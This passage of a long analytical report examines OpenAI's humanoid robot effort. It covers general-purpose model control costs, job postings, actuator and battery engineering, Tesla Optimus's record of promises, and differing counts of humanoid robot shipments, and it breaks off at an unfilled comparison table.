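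Slow decisions also matter when nothing is falling over. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) puts a single inference at 18.56 seconds and compares Astra's delays with a BMW production line, where a part must be loaded every 37 seconds. At that rate Astra could complete one decision per part, but not quite two. The same article reports that putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55.

Cost varies widely with the set-up. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) gives figures from Nvidia's study. In the version that scored 74.8 percent, each success used 30.9 million tokens and cost about $36.40. Direct control scored 66.3 percent and cost $1.96 per task. Most users would give up eight or nine percentage points for a price nearly 19 times lower, so few would choose the configuration behind the headline score. Toropov's physical robot cost about $5 per attempt.

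Supervising a specialised policy can save money and improve results. In Galbot's RoboDojo trials, direct control used 1.13 billion tokens for 13 successes, or 87 million per success. Correcting π0.5, a specialised policy, used 625 million tokens for 24 successes, or 26 million per success.

These figures are for a model released in September, and models are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published ten days after Fortune's report, ranks two general-purpose models above every dedicated robot model in its index. It credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with speeding up progress. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months.

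Playground calculates that if that pace continued, within a year the best system would complete 90 percent of the most difficult tasks in a major test on physical robots. Each task would take minutes and cost roughly $12. The projection assumes that the pace of three unusual months will hold for the next twelve. Even if it is right, $12 would pay a robot operator in California for about 20 minutes, so many household chores would still be cheaper to do by hand. Playground acknowledges that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

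On 25 November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test of ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only its notes and code. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. This is closer to OpenAI's problem than a test with a fixed arm, but success in simulation would still have to carry over to a physical robot.

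### A faster route to robots, or a retreat

Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had heard about the reorganisation beforehand, told Fortune that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, the company will apply its general-purpose models to robots much as it already applies them to programming or legal work. Researchers who want to improve how robots are controlled should work where OpenAI trains those models, so they can influence what the next one learns. A separate team would have to wait for each new model and adapt it.

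The experiments support part of this argument. Astra beat specialised models at recognising objects, following instructions and correcting mistakes, and OpenAI would have been foolish to keep building a weaker substitute for those abilities. The experiments give less support to the idea that OpenAI can do without specialised models altogether. The best results on tasks involving difficult contact came from using Astra and π0.5 together, and the humanoid needed a separate controller to stay upright. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that most participants at IROS, a large robotics conference, expected general and specialised models to divide the work.

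Researchers disagree about how long that division will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot, which would need a small local model whenever its internet connection failed. Speed may improve with each release, but the connection problem will remain as long as the model runs in a data centre. O'Shei reports a different objection from Russ Tedrake of MIT, that companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce.

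OpenAI may instead have been trying to save money. Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests", the company had closed Sora, and it was losing billions of dollars a quarter while preparing to sell shares. A humanoid is an expensive project with no prospect of revenue soon. OpenAI has also closed a robotics team before, and then too it said that other research offered a faster route to general intelligence.

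But Shao describes reassignments, not job cuts, and most of the robotics vacancies in early December were for hardware. OpenAI would have little reason to hire more hardware staff if it had given up on the robot. The empty booth doesn't favor either reading, since a team that has just lost its name and managers might well miss a conference whatever its future. Both readings could also be true. If Astra's successors can supply most of a robot's intelligence, OpenAI can cancel the separate brain, save the computing power and still build the robot.

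The drawback for OpenAI is that its rivals can make the same saving. 未尽研究 quotes Nvidia's Fan as saying that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly better than Astra in his team's robot framework. A robot maker without its own model could rent one from either company. OpenAI's humanoid would then have to stand out through its body, its fast local control and how well the two work together. That work now involves both Chen's researchers and Brockman's engineers, who were on the same team until November.

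## What it takes to build the body

OpenAI has not shown any of its robot's hardware, so its job advertisements are the best public evidence of what it is building. humanoid.guide cites a Forbes count of 19 open robotics posts in early September 2026, including four for actuators and a programme manager to coordinate the actuator work. By 20 September there were 27, up from 11 in May, according to Cross (2026) in *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K*. TMTPost gave the same count in October, when it was about a month old, and named the four actuator jobs, which covered overall design, electromagnetics, gears and the electrical side of the test equipment. humanoid.guide's *OpenAI robotics hiring expands, raising stakes for humanoids* lists an actuator design engineer among the 11 posts in May, so OpenAI was planning custom joints before Altman announced a humanoid.

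### What the vacancies imply

OpenAI is offering a salary of $342,000 to $445,000 for an *Actuator Design Engineer* to lead the design of custom actuators. A company that wanted to run its model on somebody else's robot would have little use for such an engineer. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* would follow the actuators from early prototypes through reliability testing to "production readiness", and would work with suppliers and manufacturing.

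Guy Hoffman, a professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at Cornell University, read all 27 of the OpenAI job advertisements for Business Insider. He concluded, according to TMTPost, that OpenAI was assembling a team to design custom robots. He saw mentions of laser rangefinders and batteries as a faint hint of a mobile robot without a power cable, but couldn't tell whether it would have wheels or legs. Because few of the jobs were in electronics, he inferred that OpenAI would probably buy standard cameras, microphones and laser scanners.

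Later vacancies support the first inference and weaken the second. On 23 November, ten days after Fortune reported the reorganisation, OpenAI's careers page listed at least 16 robotics jobs. One was to work on a battery pack, which makes a cordless robot much more likely. Seven were in electronics, circuit boards or firmware (the software inside a device), so electronics is no longer a small part of the hiring. OpenAI may still buy its cameras, but in August it advertised for an engineer to design "novel tactile, proprioceptive and force sensor solutions" (OpenAI, 2026). Proprioceptive sensors measure the robot's own posture and movement.

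The table compares the hardware and control posts with those on OpenAI's list from mid-August.

| Area | Mid-August | 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and actuators | Actuator design; electromagnetic design; gear design | Motor design and prototyping; manufacturing; testing; a technician |
| Electronics and firmware | Electrical engineer; firmware engineer | The same two, plus onboard computing, circuit board layout, two posts for testing circuit boards and a manager for embedded systems |
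| Structure, heat and sensing | Mechanical design; thermal simulation; touch and force sensing; soft goods (fabric and padding) | Battery pack |
| Whole robots | Prototyping technician; field engineer | Test engineer |
| Control and safety | Robotics software; lead safety engineer | The same two, plus control systems |

OpenAI had closed August's three actuator design posts by 28 October, when no job title on its list began with "Actuator". The reorganisation is an unlikely explanation, because it became public about two weeks later. OpenAI could have filled the posts or cancelled them. The November vacancies make it more likely that it filled them, because a company that had given up on its own motors would hardly look for someone to manufacture them or need a dynamometer, a machine that measures a motor's torque under load. The new titles fit a programme that is moving from designing actuators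 to building and testing them, although OpenAI may have just renamed some of the jobs.

TMTPost's columnist theorizes that the robots are mainly for recording training data. This would explain why OpenAI is designing expensive motors without naming a production target, since better motors would give cleaner recordings. But a lab that needed only a few dozen such robots would have little reason to hire a manufacturing engineer, so OpenAI seems to want at least the option of making them in quantity.

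### Inside an actuator

Suppose the robot holds a 5-kilogram bag of rice with its arm stretched out, so that the bag is 0.6 metres from the shoulder. The shoulder must supply a torque, or turning force, equal to the bag's weight times that distance:

torque = m g r = 5 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 29 newton metres

The arm's own weight adds 12 newton metres if the arm weighs 4 kilograms and its centre of mass is halfway along. Starting the lift, even fairly gently (at 5 radians per second squared), adds about 11 more. The shoulder therefore needs about 53 newton metres in total to lift the bag of rice.

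An electric motor produces torque when current flows through copper coils close to permanent magnets. A motor small enough to fit in a shoulder might turn at 3,000 revolutions a minute but produce only about half a newton metre of torque. Gears reduce the speed and increase the torque. With a gear ratio of 100, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint and, ignoring friction, the joint receives 100 times the motor's torque. The motor then needs to supply 0.53 newton metres to produce 53 at the joint, which can still turn through 180 degrees in a second.

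Many robots get such a ratio from a strain wave gear, often called a harmonic drive. An oval plug on the motor's shaft sits inside a thin steel cup with teeth around its rim, and pushes the cup outwards against a rigid toothed ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth, a hundredth of a turn. Many teeth are in contact at once, so the gear has almost no play. But the cup bends twice with every turn of the motor, or 360,000 times an hour at 3,000 revolutions a minute, and the steel has to withstand this for years.

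High ratios also make a joint harder to push. When the joint turns at speed ω, a motor geared at ratio N turns at Nω. If J is the inertia of the motor's rotor (its resistance to changes in speed), its kinetic energy is

½ J (Nω)² = ½ (N²J) ω²

The joint therefore behaves as if it carried an inertia of N²J. A gear ratio of 100 multiplies the rotor's apparent inertia by 10,000. When the hand hits a table, the impact has to stop the spinning rotor as well as the arm, which makes the contact stiffer. The gears also multiply the motor's friction, so the arm may barely move when a person pushes it.

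A lower gear ratio makes the arm gentler but needs more torque from the motor. Torque is roughly proportional to current, and the heat in the coils to the current squared, so ten times the torque produces a hundred times the heat. The table applies this trade-off to the shoulder above, with a rotor inertia of 0.00003 kilogram metres squared.

| Gear ratio | Torque the motor must supply | Heat in the coils, compared with a ratio of 100 | Extra mass the rotor seems to add at the hand |
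|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 newton metres | 100 times | 8 grams |
| 30 | 1.8 newton metres | 11 times | 75 grams |
| 100 | 0.53 newton metres | 1 | 830 grams |

No small motor could tolerate a hundred times the heat for long, so an engineer who chooses a gear ratio of 10 must fit a larger motor. A robot holding the rice in place does no mechanical work, but its motors still need cooling because current keeps heating the coils. A fan adds noise and liquid cooling adds weight, so designers try to conduct the heat into the robot's frame. This is probably why OpenAI wanted an engineer to simulate heat flow.

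An actuator also contains sensors. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and an error of 0.1 degrees at the shoulder shifts a hand 0.6 metres away by about a millimetre. Designers often put one encoder on the motor and another on the joint, because the gears between them flex. The controller can estimate the joint's torque from the motor's current, but friction in the gears makes the estimate inaccurate at high gear ratios. A separate torque sensor is more accurate but costs more.

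Engineers compare actuators by torque density, usually the torque in newton metres divided by the actuator's mass in kilograms. Torque density matters especially in an arm because the shoulder has to lift the elbow's actuator too. An extra kilogram at an elbow 0.3 metres away adds about 3 newton metres to the shoulder's load, even when the hand is empty. On a legged robot, the hips, knees and ankles carry that kilogram as well. A manufacturer can make an actuator's torque density look better by quoting a peak torque that the motor can sustain for only a few seconds.

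The best reason for OpenAI to design its own actuators is that all these choices affect one another. OpenAI has advertised for a gear specialist, at $266,000 to $380,000, with good judgement about trade-offs between performance, robustness, ease of manufacture and cost, according to a copy of the advertisement on a job board. A company that buys finished joints must accept another firm's compromises, which may suit a factory arm behind a fence. OpenAI's *Firmware Lead, Robotics* describes "co-design between robotics hardware and ML research" as the foundation of its progress. If the policy will have the robot handle dishes and touch people, for example, the engineers can choose a lower gear ratio and accept a heavier motor.

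### Hands and touch

A robot hand needs many small actuators in very little space. If the motors sit in the palm and fingers, they have to be tiny, and the hand tends to be weak or bulky. If they sit in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, the fingers can be slim and light, but tendons stretch, rub and snap, as OpenAI's first robotics team found.

To hold a one-kilogram bottle between two fingertips, each finger must press hard enough for friction to support half the weight. That takes about 10 newtons per finger if the friction coefficient is 0.5, and about 25 if it is 0.2, which is plausible for a wet bottle. A hand that always squeezed at 25 newtons would crush a paper cup, so the robot has to detect when an object begins to slip and tighten its grip within a fraction of a second. Cameras are little help because the fingers hide the point of contact.

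A touch sensor might measure pressure across a soft pad or use a small camera inside the fingertip to track how the pad deforms. In both designs, the pad wears down as the robot handles objects. A worn pad gives different readings, so a control policy trained with a new one may misjudge the robot's grip.

None of OpenAI's job titles in August or on 23 November mentions hands. The company may cover them under sensing and mechanical design, or plan to buy them. Buying hands would be the quickest way to a demonstration in 2027, but OpenAI would then depend on a supplier for the part that most limits what the robot can do. In Galbot's tests, Astra did worst when the result depended on finger contact, which suggests that a better general-purpose model won't make up for a poor hand.

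### Batteries

A 2-kilowatt-hour battery will run a robot for four hours if the robot draws 500 watts on average. At about 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable figure for a complete lithium-ion pack, the battery weighs about 10 kilograms. Doubling its capacity would add another 10 kilograms, and the legs would use some of the extra energy to carry that weight.

If the robot runs for four hours on a charge and takes two hours to recharge, it can work for at most 16 hours a day. Swapping the battery would avoid the wait, but the connectors must then withstand thousands of swaps, and a person or another robot has to do the swapping. The pack also has to survive a fall without catching fire.

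The processor draws on the same battery. Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on an Nvidia H100, which can use up to 700 watts. Adding that to the 500-watt robot would cut its running time from four hours to one hour and 40 minutes. A more efficient chip or a smaller model would use less power. Running the model in a data centre would take most of that load off the battery, but the robot would then depend on its internet connection. OpenAI's November vacancy for an electrical engineer to work on the robot's computing hardware suggests it intends to do much of the processing on board.

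### The parts that are hard to buy

Actuators can account for 40 to 60 percent of a humanoid's bill of materials, the total cost of its parts, which excludes assembly, software and development. The consulting firm McKinsey made the estimate, Forbes reported it, and humanoid.guide repeated it from Forbes without the underlying assumptions. The share depends on the design, so a robot with cheap arms and elaborate hands would divide its costs differently.

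The range does show that savings on actuators would matter most. In a robot with $30,000 of parts, the actuators would cost $12,000 to $18,000, or $400 to $600 each if there were 30 of them. Halving their price would cut the total parts cost by 20 to 30 percent. If the cameras made up 3 percent of that cost, even getting them free would save only $900.

A company that designs its own actuators still depends on suppliers for some of the parts, and humanoid.guide names three that are hard to get in quantity. Cross argues that dependence on hardware ended OpenAI's first robotics programme, and that owning everything from the motors to the electronics removes it. Zaremba, however, blamed the closure on a lack of data.

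Few companies make harmonic drives, a type of gear used in robot joints. Their steel cups must be thin enough to flex and tough enough not to crack, which takes good steel, careful heat treatment and very precise teeth. A new supplier can copy the shape much faster than it can show that the gear will last for years.

Roller screws also come from few suppliers. They turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, which is useful in a leg's heavily loaded joints. Several threaded rollers sit between a central screw and an outer nut and spread the load over many contacts. The threads have to match very closely, or a few of them take most of the load and wear out. Grinding them is slow and needs specialised machines, so a supplier cannot quickly double its output.

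Rare earth magnets give a small motor a strong magnetic field. They are a political problem as well as an industrial one, because most rare earth processing takes place in China. OpenAI could buy finished magnets from another country and still depend on Chinese material. Ferrite magnets are an alternative, but they are much weaker, so a motor that uses them has to be larger to produce the same torque.

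These limits are easy to miss when building only a few robots. Ten prototypes with 30 actuators each need 300 actuators, which a good workshop can assemble from catalogue parts. Ten thousand robots need 300,000, and a shortage of any one part can stop the production line. OpenAI would also be competing with every other humanoid maker for the same components. *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot* says global shipments of humanoids rose 272 percent in the first half of 2026.

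### Is the brain harder than the body?

According to TMTPost, Altman told Fortune that the details of the robot's design were "less important than really figuring out... the brain". Musk has called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing". This is because its components and supply chain are largely new, according to humanoid.guide. Each man has a reason for his emphasis, since Altman's company sells AI models and Musk has production delays to explain.

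Developers can separate the two problems by having a skilled person teleoperate the robot. If the person can do a job that the policy can't, the body is good enough and the brain is the limit. If the person fails too, the cause is probably the body or the controls. In the shirt-folding test, π0.7 did about as well as the expert operators, so a better model might not have helped much unless the arms or the controls also improved. Most developers don't publish such comparisons, so Altman's claim is hard to test across many kinds of jobs.

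For a first demonstration, Altman is probably right. A company can already buy a walking humanoid such as the Unitree G1, but nobody sells an AI model that can reliably do unfamiliar housework. A demonstration also needs only one robot to work for an afternoon, with engineers and spare parts nearby.

A fleet has to meet a much higher standard of reliability. Suppose each of a robot's 30 actuators runs for an average of 10,000 hours before it fails, and any failure stops the robot. The robot will then break down about every 333 hours, or every three weeks if it works 16 hours a day. A fleet of 1,000 on that schedule would have nearly 50 breakdowns a day from actuators alone. Reducing that to one breakdown per robot per year would require actuators that last an average of about 175,000 hours. Better software can reduce the strain on the joints, but a robot with a cracked gear still needs a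 repair.

Tesla's experience supports Musk here, since it had car factories and its own motor designers and still missed its production target for 2025.

Salaries are weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. Cross points out that the best-paid robotics vacancy, at up to $500,000, was for a machine learning engineer working on data systems, and concludes that OpenAI is more worried about data than hardware. But the actuator designer's salary goes up to $445,000, and machine learning engineers are highly paid everywhere.

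Manufacturing could become OpenAI's main obstacle if models keep improving at their current rate, though the brain is the harder problem today. General-purpose models have become much better at controlling robots within a few months. Hardware takes longer to improve. A 1,000-hour endurance test takes six weeks of continuous running, and if a gear breaks in the fifth week, the engineers have to redesign it, wait for new parts and start again. OpenAI expects its programme manager for actuators to understand these delays, including parts with long delivery times.

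### Does the robot need a human shape?

Altman argues that the world is built for human bodies. If so, a robot with a humanlike reach, width and grip could work in existing homes and workplaces and use existing tools. It could also move from one job to another, so a factory could make one model in large numbers instead of a different machine for each task. Recordings of people's movements, used as training data, are also easier to transfer to a robot with similar limbs.

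The argument is strongest for arms and hands, because door handles, cupboards and power drills all require something like a human reach and grip. The argument is weaker for a head or face, since a robot's cameras can go wherever the view is best.

According to TMTPost, Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the robot maker Agility, argued in October 2026 that the human shape is the easy part, and that it may be pointless without the matching function and an understanding of the physics behind it. He thinks other companies have copied the human outline without understanding what it is for. A person's leg, for instance, stores energy in its tendons and yields when the foot lands. A robot leg of the same length with stiff, highly geared joints does neither, and it may walk badly however human it looks. Agility makes its own two-legged robot, so Hurst has a commercial interest in criticising his competitors'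 designs.

TMTPost's columnist argues that companies defend the human shape as an engineering choice that avoids rebuilding the workplace, then promote it as a companion for the home. A familiar shape may well help people accept a robot, but it can also lead them to expect human abilities it lacks.

A robot on wheels keeps most of the advantages of arms and hands and costs less than one with legs. Two legs with six joints each need 12 of the 30 actuators in the examples above, including some of the most powerful, while a wheeled base might need four motors. A wheeled base can also carry a heavy battery close to the floor, and it stays upright if the power fails, whereas a two-legged robot needs power to balance. Skild's revenue comes mostly from manipulation, which suggests that customers are paying mainly for arms and hands.

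Legs are worth their cost where the ground is uneven or there are stairs. A wheeled robot can work all day in a warehouse but would be stuck on one floor of a house. OpenAI's plans give reasons for both wheels and legs, because data centres have flat floors, while construction sites have rubble, trenches and temporary steps.

A specialised machine can be a better choice than a humanoid when there is enough of one job to keep it busy. A dishwasher needs no fingers, and a humanoid washing dishes by hand would take longer and break more plates. People have usually adapted the surroundings to suit specialised machines, by installing water pipes, rails or conveyor belts. The humanoid's best opportunity is in the remaining jobs, such as loading the dishwasher, wiping the table and picking clothes up off the floor, none of which would justify its own machine. If a humanoid costs six times as much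 as a specialised machine, it has to replace more than six of them to be cheaper, and do each job well enough to be an acceptable substitute.

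## Tesla Optimus and the other humanoid makers

Several companies, including Tesla since 2021, are betting that one humanoid can do enough different jobs to pay for itself. Tesla has produced prototypes roughly on schedule but has repeatedly missed its dates for volume production. OpenAI plans its first demonstration for 2027, and Tesla's delays show how long the stages after a demonstration can take.

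### Five years of Optimus

Musk announced the robot at a Tesla event on 19 August 2021. Tesla had no machine to show, so a performer in a white bodysuit danced on stage. The planned robot would be 173 centimetres tall, weigh 57 kilograms and carry about 20 kilograms. Musk expected a prototype the next year.

Tesla met that date. On 30 September 2022 a prototype with exposed wiring walked across a stage without a cable. Staff then wheeled out a sleeker prototype that had actuators designed by Tesla but could not yet walk. Musk guessed that the robot would cost less than $20,000. A second generation followed in December 2023, which Tesla said was 10 kilograms lighter, walked 30 percent faster and had touch sensors in its fingers. Tesla followed an interim version 2.5 with a third generation, which has a new hand and is intended for mass production, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3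 q1 2026 earnings* (2026).

People were controlling the robots at some of the best-known Optimus demonstrations. In January 2024, Musk posted a video of an Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed an operator's hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's, and Musk added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla party in a film studio near Los Angeles. Employees operated them remotely for much of the evening, as one robot's operator admitted to a guest who asked. In December 2025, an Optimus at an event in Miami raised both hands to its head and fell over backwards. The gesture resembled someone taking off a virtual reality headset, which suggests that the robot was copying a remote operator.

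The Los Angeles party still gave evidence about the robot's body, but almost none about its control policy. Many guests couldn't tell whether a person was controlling the robot. OpenAI could avoid this confusion in 2027 by stating who or what is operating its robot.

Optimus's most recent showing was at an ice rink event in London on 5 and 6 December 2026, where a robot waved to visitors and they could take selfies with it. Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026) notes that the robot had no British price, order page or delivery date.

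### The 10,000 robots of 2025

On an earnings call in January 2025, Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. He doubted Tesla would build exactly 10,000 but was confident it would build several thousand. He later predicted 5,000 for the year, but TechYes thought Tesla was unlikely to have built that many.

The best outside estimate is far lower. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) lists Tesla among companies that each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025. Even 500 would be 5 percent of the original plan. Tesla had not delivered any robots to outside customers, so the estimate probably refers to machines for its own use. In January 2026 Musk said that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in the company's factories.

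The table sets Musk's main dated promises beside what happened.

| When he spoke | Promise | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype, probably in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| September 2022 | People could probably buy one within three to five years | Not on sale; the range ends in 2027 |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 | A few hundred robots at most in 2025; no deliveries to other companies in 2026 |
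| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots in 2025 | Missed by about 95 percent or more |
| Later in 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 | Missed by about 90 percent or more |
| October 2025 | Version 3 on show in February or March 2026, and a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Most of the line was in place by October 2026, but Musk was still promising a video of unscripted work |
| January 2026 | Production to begin before the end of the year | Tesla announced the start on 21 October |
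| October 2026 | A video of unscripted tasks within a month or two | In November he again said within two months |
| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |

Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports the October 2025 promises and quotes Musk as saying the new robot would look so real that people would have to poke it. Tesla started production in 2026, but this was on time only by a revised schedule. When Musk announced the end-of-2026 date, Longport described it as a postponement.

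Musk kept promises that required only one working robot or the opening of a production line, but missed those that involved thousands of robots. If Tesla delivers to its first outside customers at the end of 2027, more than five years will have passed since its prototype walked on stage. At the same pace, a robot that OpenAI first showed in mid-2027 would reach customers in the second half of 2032. OpenAI could be quicker because it can buy parts and use models that did not exist in 2022, but it has no existing factories.

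### Optimus at the end of 2026

In its previous quarterly report, Tesla said that construction for Optimus had begun at its factory in Fremont, California, in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. In its latest report, published on 21 October and quoted in Chinese by 胡 (2026) in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, Tesla said that production had started and that these robots were the first built to production quality. It said it would keep changing the hardware, but that its manufacturing process was now suitable for a commercial product.

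Tesla did not say how many Optimus robots it had made. 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla's report also gives no orders or revenue for Optimus and leaves the entry for production capacity blank. Tesla has not set a price, though in October 2024 Musk said he hoped the robot would cost $20,000 to $30,000 when made in large volumes.

On the earnings call, Musk said that most of a line designed for a million robots a year was in place, but that reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, would take at least another year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla must first finish the AI, make some of the custom gears more reliable, and ensure that the robot does not wear out after a month of use. The hand is the hardest part because its fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant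 rubbing, and they cannot heal as skin does. Musk expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and then deliver robots to other companies for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. He told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

Until then, Tesla will use the new robots mainly for training. Its cars send back recordings from millions of drivers, but the company has no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them for what it calls the Optimus Academy. A Tesla engineer said on the call that each policy starts from recordings of people and then improves through reinforcement learning, in simulation and on real robots. From about April 2027, the robots should also carry AI5, a Tesla chip with roughly ten times the computing power of the current one.

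At its planned rate of 20,000 a week, the Fremont line would make more humanoids in one week than the world shipped in the first half of 2026, by the lowest of the counts discussed below. Tesla is also preparing a plant in Texas for a fourth version of Optimus, with a target of 10 million a year, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). These figures are design capacities, and nobody has shown that there are buyers for so many robots.

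Musk repeated the schedule at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he expects Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. According to 克雷西's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！马斯克：全球没对手* (2026), he also said that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue and that volume production is 10 to 100 times harder than designing a prototype. A million robots would need 14 million harmonic drives, six times what the world now makes in a year.

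The promised video matters more for judging Optimus than any of these targets. Musk told investors in October that many impressive humanoid demonstrations are scripted, and that Tesla would show tasks nobody had programmed in advance. By his first estimate, the video was due by about 21 December. 科创板日报's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！马斯克：两个月内放出交互视频* (2026) reported on 19 November that he now expected it within two months, so it could come as late as January.

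### Musk and OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, left its board in 2018, started the competitor xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024 over its departure from its nonprofit mission. But neither he nor Tesla appears to have responded publicly to OpenAI's plan for a humanoid. The closest he came was at the annual meeting, where he said, as 克雷西 reports, that no direct rival anywhere could really mass-produce robots. He was talking about the whole industry rather than OpenAI, which has no robot to produce.

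Whether the remark is true depends on what counts as mass production. Nobody makes a million humanoids a year, but the Chinese company AgiBot shipped more than 8,000 in six months, many times what Tesla is thought to have built in all of 2025. Lambert thinks XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla.

### Where the 272 percent comes from

Smart Analytics Global, a small research firm in California, estimates that about 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 272 percent from a year earlier. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reported the estimate on 11 August, and Koetsier's website repeated the percentage in its report on OpenAI's robot. GDN Online (2026), which took the same data from Bloomberg, gives 5,100 shipments for the first half of 2025. The rounded figures give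 a rise of 275 percent, close enough to confirm the firm's calculation.

Other organisations counted the same six months and got different totals.

| Who counted | Robots shipped, first half of 2026 | Rise in a year | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | 272% | Over 97% by maker, over 85% by customer |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide | Nearly 300% | AgiBot and Unitree alone: about 75% |
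| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | 432% | 77.9% or 95%, depending on the report |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers | Not given | Almost all |
| Committee of 100, an industry body (China) | Over 40,000 from China | Not given | 97% |

The first Chinese total comes from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and the second from Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The highest total is about twice the lowest, perhaps partly because definitions differ. IDC, for instance, counts machines of "semi-human form", including robots on wheels, as Tarre (2026) explains in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*. The Chinese organisations also exist to promote the industry, so the three research firms' totals are safer to rely on,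 and the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than 19,000 to 25,000.

IDC's growth rate is much higher than the others partly because it starts from a lower base. An increase of 432 percent to 25,000 implies about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025, fewer than Smart Analytics Global counted. IDC counted close to 18,000 for all of 2025, which leaves about 13,300 for the second half. On those figures, shipments grew by nearly 90 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, which is still very fast but a better indication of the current pace than 432 percent.

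Reports of IDC's data also differ on China's share of humanoid robot shipments. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) puts it at 77.9%, or more than 19,000 robots, while Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) puts it at 95%. The 77.9% figure probably counts robots sold in China and the 95% figure counts robots from Chinese companies, since Smart Analytics Global found a similar gap between Chinese makers' share and Chinese customers' share.

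If Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of 19,100 robots, Tesla, Figure, 1X, Agility, Boston Dynamics and all other non-Chinese makers together shipped fewer than 600 in six months. If Chinese companies made 95 percent of 25,000, the rest of the world shipped about 1,250.

### Shipments, orders and useful work

Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into research, the production of training data, or entertainment such as dancing at shopping centres. About 19 percent serve or guide the public, for example in unstaffed pharmacies. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and warehousing for 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots worldwide.

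Smart Analytics Global found seemingly the opposite, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70 percent of shipments. The difference may be due to how much "commercial" covers. A company that rents out robots to perform at parties is a commercial customer, and Counterpoint Research says AgiBot's small X2 is popular in that rental market. Narrower categories are more informative about whether humanoids can do physical work that somebody needs done.

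Even the factory figure includes trials, so it is only an upper limit on productive use. Counterpoint Research expects many pilot projects to turn into larger deployments in the second half of the year. Some robots are also sold for use within the humanoid industry. Leju Robotics, the fifth-largest maker, has placed its robots in several centres that record data for training humanoids. These sales bring in revenue, but they'll continue only if businesses pay to use the robots trained on the data.

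Tarre reports that companies had ordered more than 35,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, according to IDC, and that makers shipped nearly 18,000 that year. An order can be a firm contract or only an upper limit. In December 2025, for example, 1X agreed to make up to 10,000 of its NEO robots available over five years to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, but nobody is committed to taking that many. A manufacturer's target is even less firm. The Chinese maker UBTECH shipped about a thousand robots in the first half of 2026 and is aiming for 5,000 of its Walker S series over the full year.

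IDC's 2025 figures of about $440 million in revenue from 18,000 robots give an average price of roughly $24,000. Smart Analytics Global's 2026 forecast of $1.6 billion from 60,000 robots gives about $27,000. Small entertainment robots pull these averages down, so they are a poor guide to the price of a robot strong enough for factory work.

### Seven makers compared

The table compares the companies OpenAI would most likely compete with. The fifth-ranked company in Counterpoint Research's ranking shipped 650 robots in the first half of 2026, so lower-ranked companies shipped no more than that. Except for AgiBot's, the prices, customers and tasks come mainly from announcements made between 2024 and January 2026, and some will have changed.

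| Company | Units shipped, first half of 2026 | Price | Named customers | Work without a person in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
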